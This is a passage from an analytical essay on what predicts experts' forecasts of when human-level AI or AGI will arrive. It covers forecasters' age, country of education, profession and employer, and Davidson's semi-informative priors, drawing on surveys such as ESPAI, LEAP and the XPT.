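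The two kinds of event are partly linked. Maes's colleagues expected a superhuman AI to develop uploading immediately, so anyone who shares that belief and predicts early AI is also predicting early immortality. A good test would compare these people with researchers who expect the same technology but don't think it will save their lives. AI Impacts suggests another way to test for wishful thinking, which is to check whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A correlation wouldn't prove that hope had shaped the dates, because people who work on AI might be both more optimistic and better informed, but finding no correlation would be evidence against wishful thinking.

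Differences between older and younger predictors in a dataset that spans decades may also reflect period or generation rather than age, because a person's age is the year of the prediction minus the year of birth. The median prediction in the whole dataset put human-level AI 30 years away, and all six predictions made before 1980 put it closer than that. If those early predictors were younger than average, their optimism could have hidden a tendency for older people to give earlier dates. However, the year of a prediction is only weakly correlated with the predicted wait (0.13).

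A survey avoids part of this problem because everyone answers at about the same time, but its respondents still belong to different generations. Groups of different ages may also differ in what they believe about AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom describe one of their groups, leading AI researchers, as senior and older than the average academic. Another group came from conferences on AGI and was committed to the view that the field should return to building general intelligence. A difference between the two groups' predicted dates could come from that commitment as easily as from age.

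The people in the MIRI dataset also chose to share their predictions. AI Impacts compared public statements in the dataset with surveys of roughly similar people, and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later. AI researchers' median prediction was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one set of interviews, though the same comparison for AGI researchers gave 2033 and 2031.

This selection could bias the test in either direction. If people rarely announce a technology they won't live to see, the older predictors who do speak will mostly give near dates, and the law will seem true even if nobody's hopes affect their forecasts. But young people who choose to work on AGI may do so because they think it is close. That would give the younger predictors near dates too, and could hide a real effect of age. A correlation near zero might result from these two biases cancelling out, though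 there is no particular reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Newer evidence on age

We know of no poll with data from 2025 or 2026 that breaks down predicted AI dates by age. The closest is a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Of 4,046 randomly selected adults invited in 2024, 1,026 took part. The questionnaire described six possible effects of AI, and respondents who expected an effect chose one of six periods for it, from less than a year to more than 20 years. A negative correlation in the table means that older people tended to give earlier dates.

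| Event | Share who expect it | Correlation between age and date |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | −0.07 |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | −0.13 |
| Much better living standards | 40% | −0.04 |
| Serious deterioration of democracy | 39% | −0.07 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 34% | −0.19 |
| AI that does all jobs as well as people | 28% | −0.12 |

Only the correlations for unemployment and superintelligence were statistically significant. The correlation for AI that does all jobs was almost as large as the one for unemployment, but it fell just short of significance because fewer people expected the event and gave a date (about 270, compared with about 390).

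Older Swedes tended to give slightly earlier dates, but a wish to survive is an unlikely reason. Few people hope for mass unemployment or a superintelligence that nobody can control. Medical breakthroughs are the event on the list most likely to prolong an older person's life, and the correlation between age and predicted date for them was only −0.07. That is a weak test, because most respondents expected the breakthroughs within ten years, which would be soon enough for many of the older ones. Gender was not significantly related to any of the dates, though none of the six events is the kind of immortality that Maes had in mind.

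Knowledge of AI may explain part of the age effect. Older respondents rated their knowledge lower, with a correlation of −0.31 between age and knowledge, and people who rated their knowledge higher gave later dates for superintelligence. Holding knowledge constant reduces the correlation between age and the superintelligence date from −0.19 to about −0.15. Fors Connolly and colleagues compared four characteristics with six dates, and about one of these 24 comparisons would probably be significant by chance. But the superintelligence result is strong enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

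The Swedish data can't directly test the strong version of the law. A 30-year-old who expected superintelligence in 25 years and one who expected it in 50 would both have chosen "more than 20 years", but only the second date is near the end of a normal life.

A survey of AI researchers found no significant effect of age on their forecasts of a different event, the arrival of AI with *subjective experience*. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Such a system might not be able to do anyone's job, and HLMI might have no experiences at all.

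The team tested whether age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of generative AI predicted the year for which each person gave a 50% chance. None did among the public, and among researchers only use of generative AI did. The median date was 2043 for researchers who used it more than once a day and 2055 for those who used it once every few months. Dreksler and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and warn that outliers affected the size of the effect they found for AI use. The same outliers could have hidden a modest effect of age.

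One reader of *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, had the impression that older people with research backgrounds now give later dates than others, which is the opposite of what the law implies. The reader didn't test this, but LEAP's organisers could, since they know their experts' ages and have asked them directly about AGI. With 339 experts, the margin of error on the correlation would be about ±0.11, less than half the margin for the MIRI dataset.

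## Do career length, field, employer or country predict a forecaster's date?

Of these characteristics, only the country where a researcher studied has predicted forecast dates in several surveys. In 2016, 2019 and 2023, AI researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others did. Analysts have found no clear effect of career length, citations or gender. Economists, computer scientists and industry staff make similar forecasts of AI progress. Two small groups with a strong commitment to the subject, AGI specialists and the heads of AI companies, give much earlier dates.

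### Career length and citations

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues tested several characteristics together in a *regression*, which estimates how forecasts vary with one characteristic when the others stay the same. They measured seniority as years since a respondent started a PhD. The regression predicted the logarithm of the number of years within which the respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

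Because of the logarithm, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected wait by e^b. The coefficient for seniority was 0.097 per standard deviation, so respondents one standard deviation more senior gave timelines about 10% longer. The standard error was 0.131, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.35, or timelines between 15% shorter and 42% longer. If researchers of average seniority expected HLMI in 45 years, those one standard deviation above them might on average expect it in 38 to 64 years.

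The same conversion works for the other coefficients.

| Characteristic (2016) | Coefficient | Wait multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority, one standard deviation more | 0.097 | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| Citations (log), one standard deviation more | −0.103 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| Woman | −0.255 | 0.78 | 0.36 to 1.68 |
| Fixed-probabilities question | −0.341 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
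| Educated in Europe, compared with Asia | 0.518 | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| Educated in North America, compared with Asia | 1.050 | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |

The ranges for seniority, citations and gender all include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with effects large enough to matter. The estimate for gender is especially imprecise because only about 5% of respondents were women.

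Seniority and citations are hard to separate, because people collect citations as their careers go on. Holding citations constant means comparing junior and senior researchers who have been cited equally often, and they may differ in more than experience. The survey also had relatively few senior respondents. Respondents had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years before the survey and had about 2,700 citations each, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for a sample of people who didn't reply.

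The 2019 survey gives little reason to think that a larger sample would have shown a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had graduated longer ago gave slightly shorter timelines and highly cited people gave slightly longer ones, both the reverse of the 2016 pattern. Neither estimate was significant, and such reversals are to be expected if the true effects are close to zero. Women and respondents of other genders gave timelines about 31% shorter than men did, but that difference wasn't significant either.

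In the 2022 round of ESPAI, a simple plot of HLMI dates against years in the field shows almost no relationship, though experienced researchers tended slightly toward later dates.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also compares respondents by seniority, but on how HLMI would turn out rather than when it would arrive. The share who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 58% overall, 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations, 51% among those with at least ten years in the field, and 48% among those with at least twenty. AI Impacts describes these differences as small. They don't show whether senior researchers expect HLMI later, because someone can think it is close and will probably go well. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited.

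### Forecasts drawn from a career

Experience might still help forecasters by showing them how quickly their field improves. Someone who has worked on computer vision for 20 years can use the pace they have seen to estimate how long it will take to reach human-level ability. From about 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, informally asked AI researchers he met who had around 20 years' experience how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and most had not noticed any acceleration.

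A subfield that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% needs 400. Hanson concluded that human-level AI might be two to four centuries away at these rates. His method has the advantage of asking people about progress they have seen in an area they know well, rather than about a distant future they have to imagine.

However, the result depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years. At the same average speed, the remaining 90% will take 180 years. If the speed has been doubling every decade and keeps doubling, the rest will take only about 30 years. A researcher looking back over two decades might find it hard to tell these cases apart, particularly because nobody has a good unit for measuring the distance to human-level vision or translation.

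Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents to the 2016 ESPAI thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% in the first half. (A table in the same paper gives 65% and 11%.) But the median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2013–2016 with 2010–2013, a period in which neural networks were quickly replacing older methods for recognising images and speech.

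Hanson's veterans and these newcomers could both have been right, because they were describing different periods. The newcomers' answers may also reflect how people learn about a field. A new student doesn't yet know which results matter, and may notice more progress later simply because she understands more of it. In 2023, when the median respondent had spent five years in their area, Grace and colleagues again found that most people thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. Progress may have kept accelerating, or researchers in their first few years may nearly always have this impression. Asking the same question in a science whose output has been steady would help distinguish these explanations.

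Hanson's extrapolation now looks much too slow for at least some subfields. At the pace his veterans described, subfields would have covered only another 4% to 7% of the distance to human-level ability between 2012 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what language models can do in translation, programming and mathematics. Other subfields, such as robotic manipulation, may have progressed less, and HLMI would not arrive until the slowest subfield reached human level.

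### Country of education

In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the combined forecast of respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia was a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of those educated in Asia had since moved elsewhere to study or work.

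The size of the gap varies a great deal with the question.

| Years until a 50% chance (2016) | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 2.5 |
| Retail salespeople automatable | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| All occupations automatable | 104 | 169 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons automatable | 31 | 41 | 1.3 |
| AI researchers automatable | 109 | 124 | 1.1 |
| Truck drivers automatable | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |

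The ratios differ from row to row, so people educated in Asia don't just expect all AI progress to be faster by the same factor. The groups nearly agree about truck drivers, but also about the automation of AI research, which both consider more than a century away. This makes it harder to explain the pattern by supposing that everyone had seen the same news about self-driving vehicles and that the groups differ more over distant and vaguely defined events. Europeans gave the latest date of the three regions for truck drivers (13 years) but the earliest for AI researchers (80 years). Only some of the respondents answered the questions about jobs, so part of the variation is probably noise.

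The gap appeared again in 2019, though its size is less clear than the published text suggests. Zhang and colleagues first fitted a model with only demographic characteristics, and report that researchers educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those educated in North America. But their table gives a coefficient of −0.472 for the logarithm of the wait, which means timelines about 38% shorter, since e^−0.472 is about 0.62. They appear to have read coefficients as percentages. The reported 57% effect of the fixed-probabilities framing has the same problem, because a coefficient of −0.570 means timelines about 43% shorter. A 40-year wait would become about 23 years, rather than the 17 that a 57% reduction implies.

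Framing doesn't explain the difference between countries, although the team reported only framing as significant in their fuller model. The coefficient for Asia hardly changed (from −0.472 to −0.495), and the table still marks it as significant at the 5% level. The team also assigned the framing at random, so there is no reason people from one region would have received a particular version more often.

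Zhang and colleagues warn that none of these results would remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for testing many things at once. Their full model has 16 predictors. If none had any real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. To allow for this, Holm's correction requires the strongest result to have a *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) below 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. The *p*-value for framing is just above that threshold, at about 0.004, and the one for Asia is about 0.03.

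The country effect was much stronger in 2016, with a 95% range far from zero, and the difference has been in the same direction each time. Together, these results are better evidence than a single survey in which the effect only just reached significance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. That gap is much smaller than the 44 years found in 2016, even allowing for shorter timelines overall (24 years, down from 45), but the two figures use different comparison groups, so they don't show how much the regions have converged.

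The cause of the gap is unknown. Universities or the press in some Asian countries may give students a more optimistic picture of AI, or people there may generally expect more from technology. Respondents may read "every task" or a "50% chance" differently depending on their first language. The people who enter machine learning, publish at a leading conference and answer an American or British survey may also be a more enthusiastic group in some countries than in others. The country of someone's first degree is also an imperfect guide to where they come from, with an error rate as high as 20% according to earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues.

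To narrow this down, a survey could compare people who studied and work in Asia, people who studied there and moved to North America, and their North American colleagues. If those who moved gave dates like their new colleagues, where people work would probably matter more than their education. If they gave dates like those who stayed, differences in education, language or outlook would be a more likely explanation. Either way, a survey that recruits more people educated in Asia than the previous one will tend to report an earlier date, even if no one has changed their mind.

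### Economists, computer scientists and AI specialists

Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP, where all the experts answer the same questions. They compared each pair of groups on every question where one direction clearly meant more AI progress, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level.

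If the groups had identical views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be significant by chance. The extra 12 may not mean much, because the comparisons aren't independent. The same people answer many questions, so a few unusually optimistic economists could produce several significant results.

The test could easily miss modest differences, as the paper acknowledges. With 76 computer scientists and 76 industry staff, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. If both groups' answers followed bell curves with a gap of that size, a random member of the more optimistic group would give a higher forecast than a random member of the other group about 63% of the time. Most of the questions were also about topics such as investment, robotaxis and mathematics scores, so the answers don't directly show whether the groups give different dates for AGI.

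The experts on the panel disagreed widely, and the data rule out profession as the explanation for most of that disagreement. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Both views are common enough within each profession that knowing someone is an economist does little to predict which one they hold.

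Superforecasters differ from the experts more than the experts differ from one another. They predicted less progress than the experts did on 26% of the questions, more on 4%, and were statistically indistinguishable from them on the rest. The median superforecaster expected robotaxis to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

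Technical specialists also gave similar dates in older surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked a nearly identical question about HLMI. The median 50% date was 2065 for Walsh's robotics experts, 2061 for his other AI experts and 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. These differences are far smaller than the one between people educated in Asia and those educated in North America.

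A more recent survey separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. They also forecast economic growth, first taking everything into account and then under each scenario. The table groups the industry staff and policy specialists together as AI specialists, as the paper mostly does.

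| Group | Chance of rapid progress (middle half of answers) | Median annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% to 20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 5% to 20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5% to 15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 5% to 25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI specialists nearly agree on the chance of rapid progress but differ more over its effects. The American economy would double in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in about 13 years at 5.3%. To explain why powerful AI might add so little to growth, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Some also thought that an ageing population, trade wars or a shortage of chips and energy could offset the gains.

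Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups are small compared with differences within them. They also find that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less from views of how soon it will arrive. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so an economist and an AI engineer could give the same date for AGI but very different dates for transformative AI.

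These results come from a small and unusual sample. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Reweighting the economists to match the experience and location of those invited made little difference, but there were too few AI specialists to reweight. A group of 27 people is also too small to show much about the opinions of an entire industry.

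### AGI researchers and the missing column of experts

The MIRI dataset shows a larger difference between specialists, with AGI researchers' median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) includes Stuart Armstrong's later breakdown of the predictions by how far away the predicted dates were.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
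|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, AGI researchers were more like futurists than like other AI researchers, and people outside all three groups were the most pessimistic. AGI researchers may have chosen their specialty because they already thought AGI was close, or they may know about promising approaches that others have overlooked, but the dataset can't show which explanation is right.

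This breakdown replaced a better-known result that turned out to be a mistake. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when human-level AI would arrive. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It did record how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last category seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought.

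The spreadsheet had 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" and 33 without the label, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column. As a result, an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument for a date counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who deferred to researchers could have counted as an expert.

Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups, because each had at least one prediction with the label and one without it. Grace estimates that such duplicates made up a little over 10% of the data, so they weren't the main problem. She found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, which means the label had some connection with expertise, but not enough to support a claim about experts.

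The error also undermines the paper's comparison of how many experts and non-experts placed AI 16 to 25 years away. The correction has less effect on the finding that forecasters tend to predict AI in a couple of decades, since Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others".

Correcting the mistake removes the evidence that experts and other people give the same dates. It doesn't prove that experts know more, because two groups can give different dates without either being accurate. Grace and her colleagues had hoped to classify everyone properly and repeat the analysis, but they published the correction first so that nobody else would rely on the result.

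### Employers and self-selection

The heads of leading AI companies give much earlier dates than most experts. Murphy and colleagues note that these executives have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Even LEAP's "rapid" scenario for 2030 only roughly matches some of the executives' claims, and the experts on average expected only 23% of the panel to choose it.

Ordinary industry employment seems much more weakly associated with early dates, if at all. Industry staff on the LEAP panel made similar forecasts to academics and policy specialists. In the 2019 survey, people at universities gave timelines about 19% longer than other respondents, but the 95% range ran from 16% shorter to 69% longer. Neither survey provides much evidence about people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because LEAP recruited relatively few of them and the 2019 survey grouped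 them with everyone else outside academia.

The executives may have earlier dates because they see unreleased systems and know their companies' plans. They also have a financial interest in persuading investors and recruits that powerful AI is near. But an early date could itself lead someone to found or join an AI company. A person who expects AGI within five years may be ambitious, curious or keen to make it safer, and so has a strong reason to work where people are trying to build it. Someone who expects it in a century may prefer a university or a different industry.

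Even a modest tendency of this kind can produce a large difference between employers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, half expect AGI within ten years. If 20% of that half join AI companies, but only 5% of the others do, the companies employ 100 people with early dates and 25 with later ones. The share who expect AGI within ten years is then 80% at the companies and 46% among the 875 researchers elsewhere. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that working at an AI company had persuaded people that AGI was close, although nobody in this example has changed their mind.

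These surveys don't show how much of any real difference arises in this way, because they compare people who have already chosen their jobs. A better study would record researchers' dates before they applied for jobs and again a year or two later, and compare those who joined AI companies with those who turned down an offer from one. If only the new employees' dates moved earlier, something about the job would probably be responsible, though it could be inside knowledge or the influence of colleagues. The study would also have to follow people who left. If employees who come to doubt that AGI is near tend to resign, the remaining staff will have earlier dates on average even if the job hasn't changed their views.

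## How far do prior beliefs determine the forecast?

Two forecasters with the same job, education and information can give very different dates for AGI because they started with different assumptions about how hard it would be to build. In one simple formal model, varying this assumption within the range its designer favours changes the chance of AGI in the next ten years by a factor of six. Experiments in which people argued about AI for weeks or months suggest that such assumptions are also hard to shift, although the experiments mainly concerned AI's risks rather than its arrival date.

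### Counting the failures since 1956

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability of AGI they could reasonably assign. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

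His model treats each year as a trial in which researchers either build AGI or fail. The chance of success is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is. The forecaster chooses a *first-trial probability*, *p*, which is the chance she would have given in 1956 to success within the first year, and lowers her estimate a little after each failure. In the version Davidson mostly uses, her chance of success in the next year, after *n* failures, is

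1 / (1/p + n)

Someone who starts with p = 1/300 therefore gives the next year a chance of 1 in 370 after 70 failures. For a longer period, she multiplies the chances of failing in each year. The chance of failing next year is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n), the chance of then failing in the year after is (1/p + n) / (1/p + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so over *m* years only two terms remain:

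chance of no AGI = (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n + m − 1)

After 70 failures since 1956, p = 1/300 gives a 369/379 (97.4%) chance of no AGI in the next ten years, and so a 2.6% chance of AGI. The chance of AGI is 5.6% starting from 1/100 and 0.9% starting from 1/1000. Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. A forecaster who starts from 1/300 thinks it will take about three centuries of work to reach a 50% chance of success.

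Seventy years of failure have done little to bring these forecasters' estimates together. In 1956, one gave AGI a 1 in 100 chance of arriving within a year and the other gave it 1 in 1,000, a tenfold difference. Their chances for the next year are now 1 in 170 and 1 in 1,070, still about a sixfold difference. The pessimist has hardly changed her mind, because she expected 70 failures.

The failure to build AGI so far is much stronger evidence against an optimistic prior than against a pessimistic one. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past trials, amounts to assuming a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. It gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years, but in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson rejects the rule because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first few years, which anyone could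 have known in 1956.

He concluded that the long record of failure can't justify a very low forecast. There had been 64 failures when he wrote. He argued that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The model's other settings matter less. A forecaster who starts from 1/300 gets a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each failure double lowers this to 3.6%. Ignoring everything before 2000, on the grounds that computers as powerful as the brain were unaffordable until then, raises it to 4.8%.

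### Where the starting probability comes from

Davidson chooses *p* using four *reference classes*, groups of cases similar enough to AGI that their history might be informative. The right-hand column of the table shows the results of applying the formula above to his figures, again with 70 failures and ten years to come.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in ten years |
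|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
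| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 scientific and technical successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list omits failed projects, so his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years. For technologies that transformed society, he assumes history contains two comparable cases and gives more weight to years of rapid technical progress. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, so this class provides only an upper limit on the probability of AGI.

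Davidson checks his method against the technologies under development in 2020, which limit the annual chance of success he can assign. He supposes that scientists were then trying to build ten transformative technologies. If he gave each a high annual chance, he would have to expect several revolutions every decade, but he thinks even one in ten years is unlikely.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts recorded how long mathematicians took to resolve them, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. He thinks the ambitious technologies are the most relevant, yet his own readings of that class produce forecasts from 0.3% to 7.8%. After choosing a reference class, a forecaster therefore still has to judge how typical AGI is of that class to set the starting probability. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He also warns that such judgements may not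 reflect small changes in the definition of AGI, so the method could give the same date for two systems of somewhat different difficulty.

### Counting research and computing power

When each calendar year is a trial, a year in which a few dozen people work on AI counts as much as one in which tens of thousands do. Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as a trial. He sets the starting probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same forecast as it does with calendar-year trials.

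AI has grown faster than that. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades. If research effort grew at that rate throughout, each year of AI research would contain about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 70 failures would become 175, and the next ten years would count as 25 trials. With a starting probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years would rise from 2.6% to about 5%.

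Davidson also counts trials in computing power, with one trial for each 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 230 trials, so a period of rapid growth in computing power can add more trials than decades of slow growth. This version needs more guesses, including how much computing power equals a given amount of research and how much a company might spend on a single training run by 2036. For that spending, he considered figures from $100 million to $100 billion. The largest run in 2020 had cost about $4.6 million.

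His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made after the failures up to 2020, were as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Low starting probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The way of counting changes the forecast a good deal if the starting probability is central or high, but very little if it is low. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, allowing for some chance that AGI can't be built at all. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

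### What the prior leaves out

The obvious objection is that the person in isolation has never seen a language model. When trials are counted in years, the formula gives the same forecast whether the best system of 2026 can only play draughts or can do most of a programmer's job. Davidson accepts that the framework excludes how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which some people regard as the most important evidence.

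Davidson replies that the prior is only a starting point. A forecaster who starts at 5%, say, can then ask whether the rest of the evidence should raise or lower that figure. In 2021 he thought the state of the technology might rule out AGI for the next few years. The simplest way to include this was to assume that nobody would build AGI by 2025, which lowered his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He also noted that surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his model, so anyone who trusted the experts should raise their estimate.

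This reply is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what a forecaster has to decide. A forecaster in 2026 who starts at 5% has to judge how much several years of progress in language models should change her estimate, and the framework includes no method for doing so. If she changes it a lot, her final forecast will depend more on this judgement than on the prior.

Another objection is that the chance of success can't have been the same every year, since researchers had no hope of building AGI in 1957. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a set of separate achievements, all of them necessary. The annual chance is then close to zero at first, rises for several decades and later falls slowly. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same as before, which moved probability from the early years to later ones. The estimate for 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two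 achievements and to 6.9% with 100. But the model includes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. Someone who believes that several major ones remain would get a lower figure, but that belief requires a view about the technology itself.

### Base rates and mechanisms

Davidson reasons from *base rates*, asking how often similar projects have succeeded and how long they took. Other forecasters reason from the *mechanism*, asking what current systems can do, what makes them improve and what is still missing. Many people mix the two, but the difference comes up throughout the debates in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity.

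Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timeline forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the arguments each team recorded. One team said its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or from a longer history. Some expected AGI within about a decade because of the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had already failed.

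Looking at the mechanism can lead forecasters to an early or a late date, and so can using base rates. Some participants were impressed by the scaling hypothesis, which says that researchers can reach AGI with larger versions of existing systems and no new theory. Others thought that deep learning, the method behind those systems, was a dead end and that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. One team noted that machine-learning researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, which is track-record evidence for an earlier date.

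Forecasters who reason from the mechanism also need starting assumptions. Davidson illustrates this with two hypotheses about how much computation it will take to develop AGI. The first is based on the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ basic operations a second. The second is based on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so developers were already close to the first total but nowhere near the second. Davidson doesn't literally believe either hypothesis, but a forecaster who relies on such comparisons has to decide how much weight to give each before she can infer much about the date from the evidence.

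The two approaches lead people to treat the same benchmark result differently. Consider a model that scores over 90% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In Davidson's simplest model, the score changes nothing, because the year still ended without AGI and counts as one more failure. A less strict user of base rates might note that AGI didn't follow when AI systems mastered earlier benchmarks, and move her predicted date for AGI only slightly. Someone interested in the mechanism would want to know how the developers achieved the score. She might move her date a long way if they used a general method that also works on scientific and engineering problems, but not at all if they trained the model on very similar problems.

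Ines and Jonas, two invented forecasters, put the chance of AGI within ten years at 5% and 50%. An AI system then gets a high score on a benchmark, and both think such a score is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far away. By the rules of probability, Ines should move to 14% and Jonas to 75%. Their forecasts still differ widely, even though they agree about the strength of the evidence. If Ines instead thinks the score is only 1.2 times as likely when AGI is near, because AI systems beat so many earlier benchmarks without AGI following, she moves only to 6%. Her view of history then affects her forecast twice, by setting her starting point and by making the new result seem less informative.

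### Months of argument in the XPT

If forecasters disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. The XPT gave them a good opportunity to converge, since it lasted four months and rewarded persuasive arguments.

The discussion changed the groups' forecasts little. At the end, specialists in AI gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Hadshar notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most of all on those about AI.

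Superforecasters and experts were closer on dates. Both groups forecast when developers would publicly demonstrate a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, and their 90% ranges overlapped heavily (2035 to 2120 and 2029 to 2097). They also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

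| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

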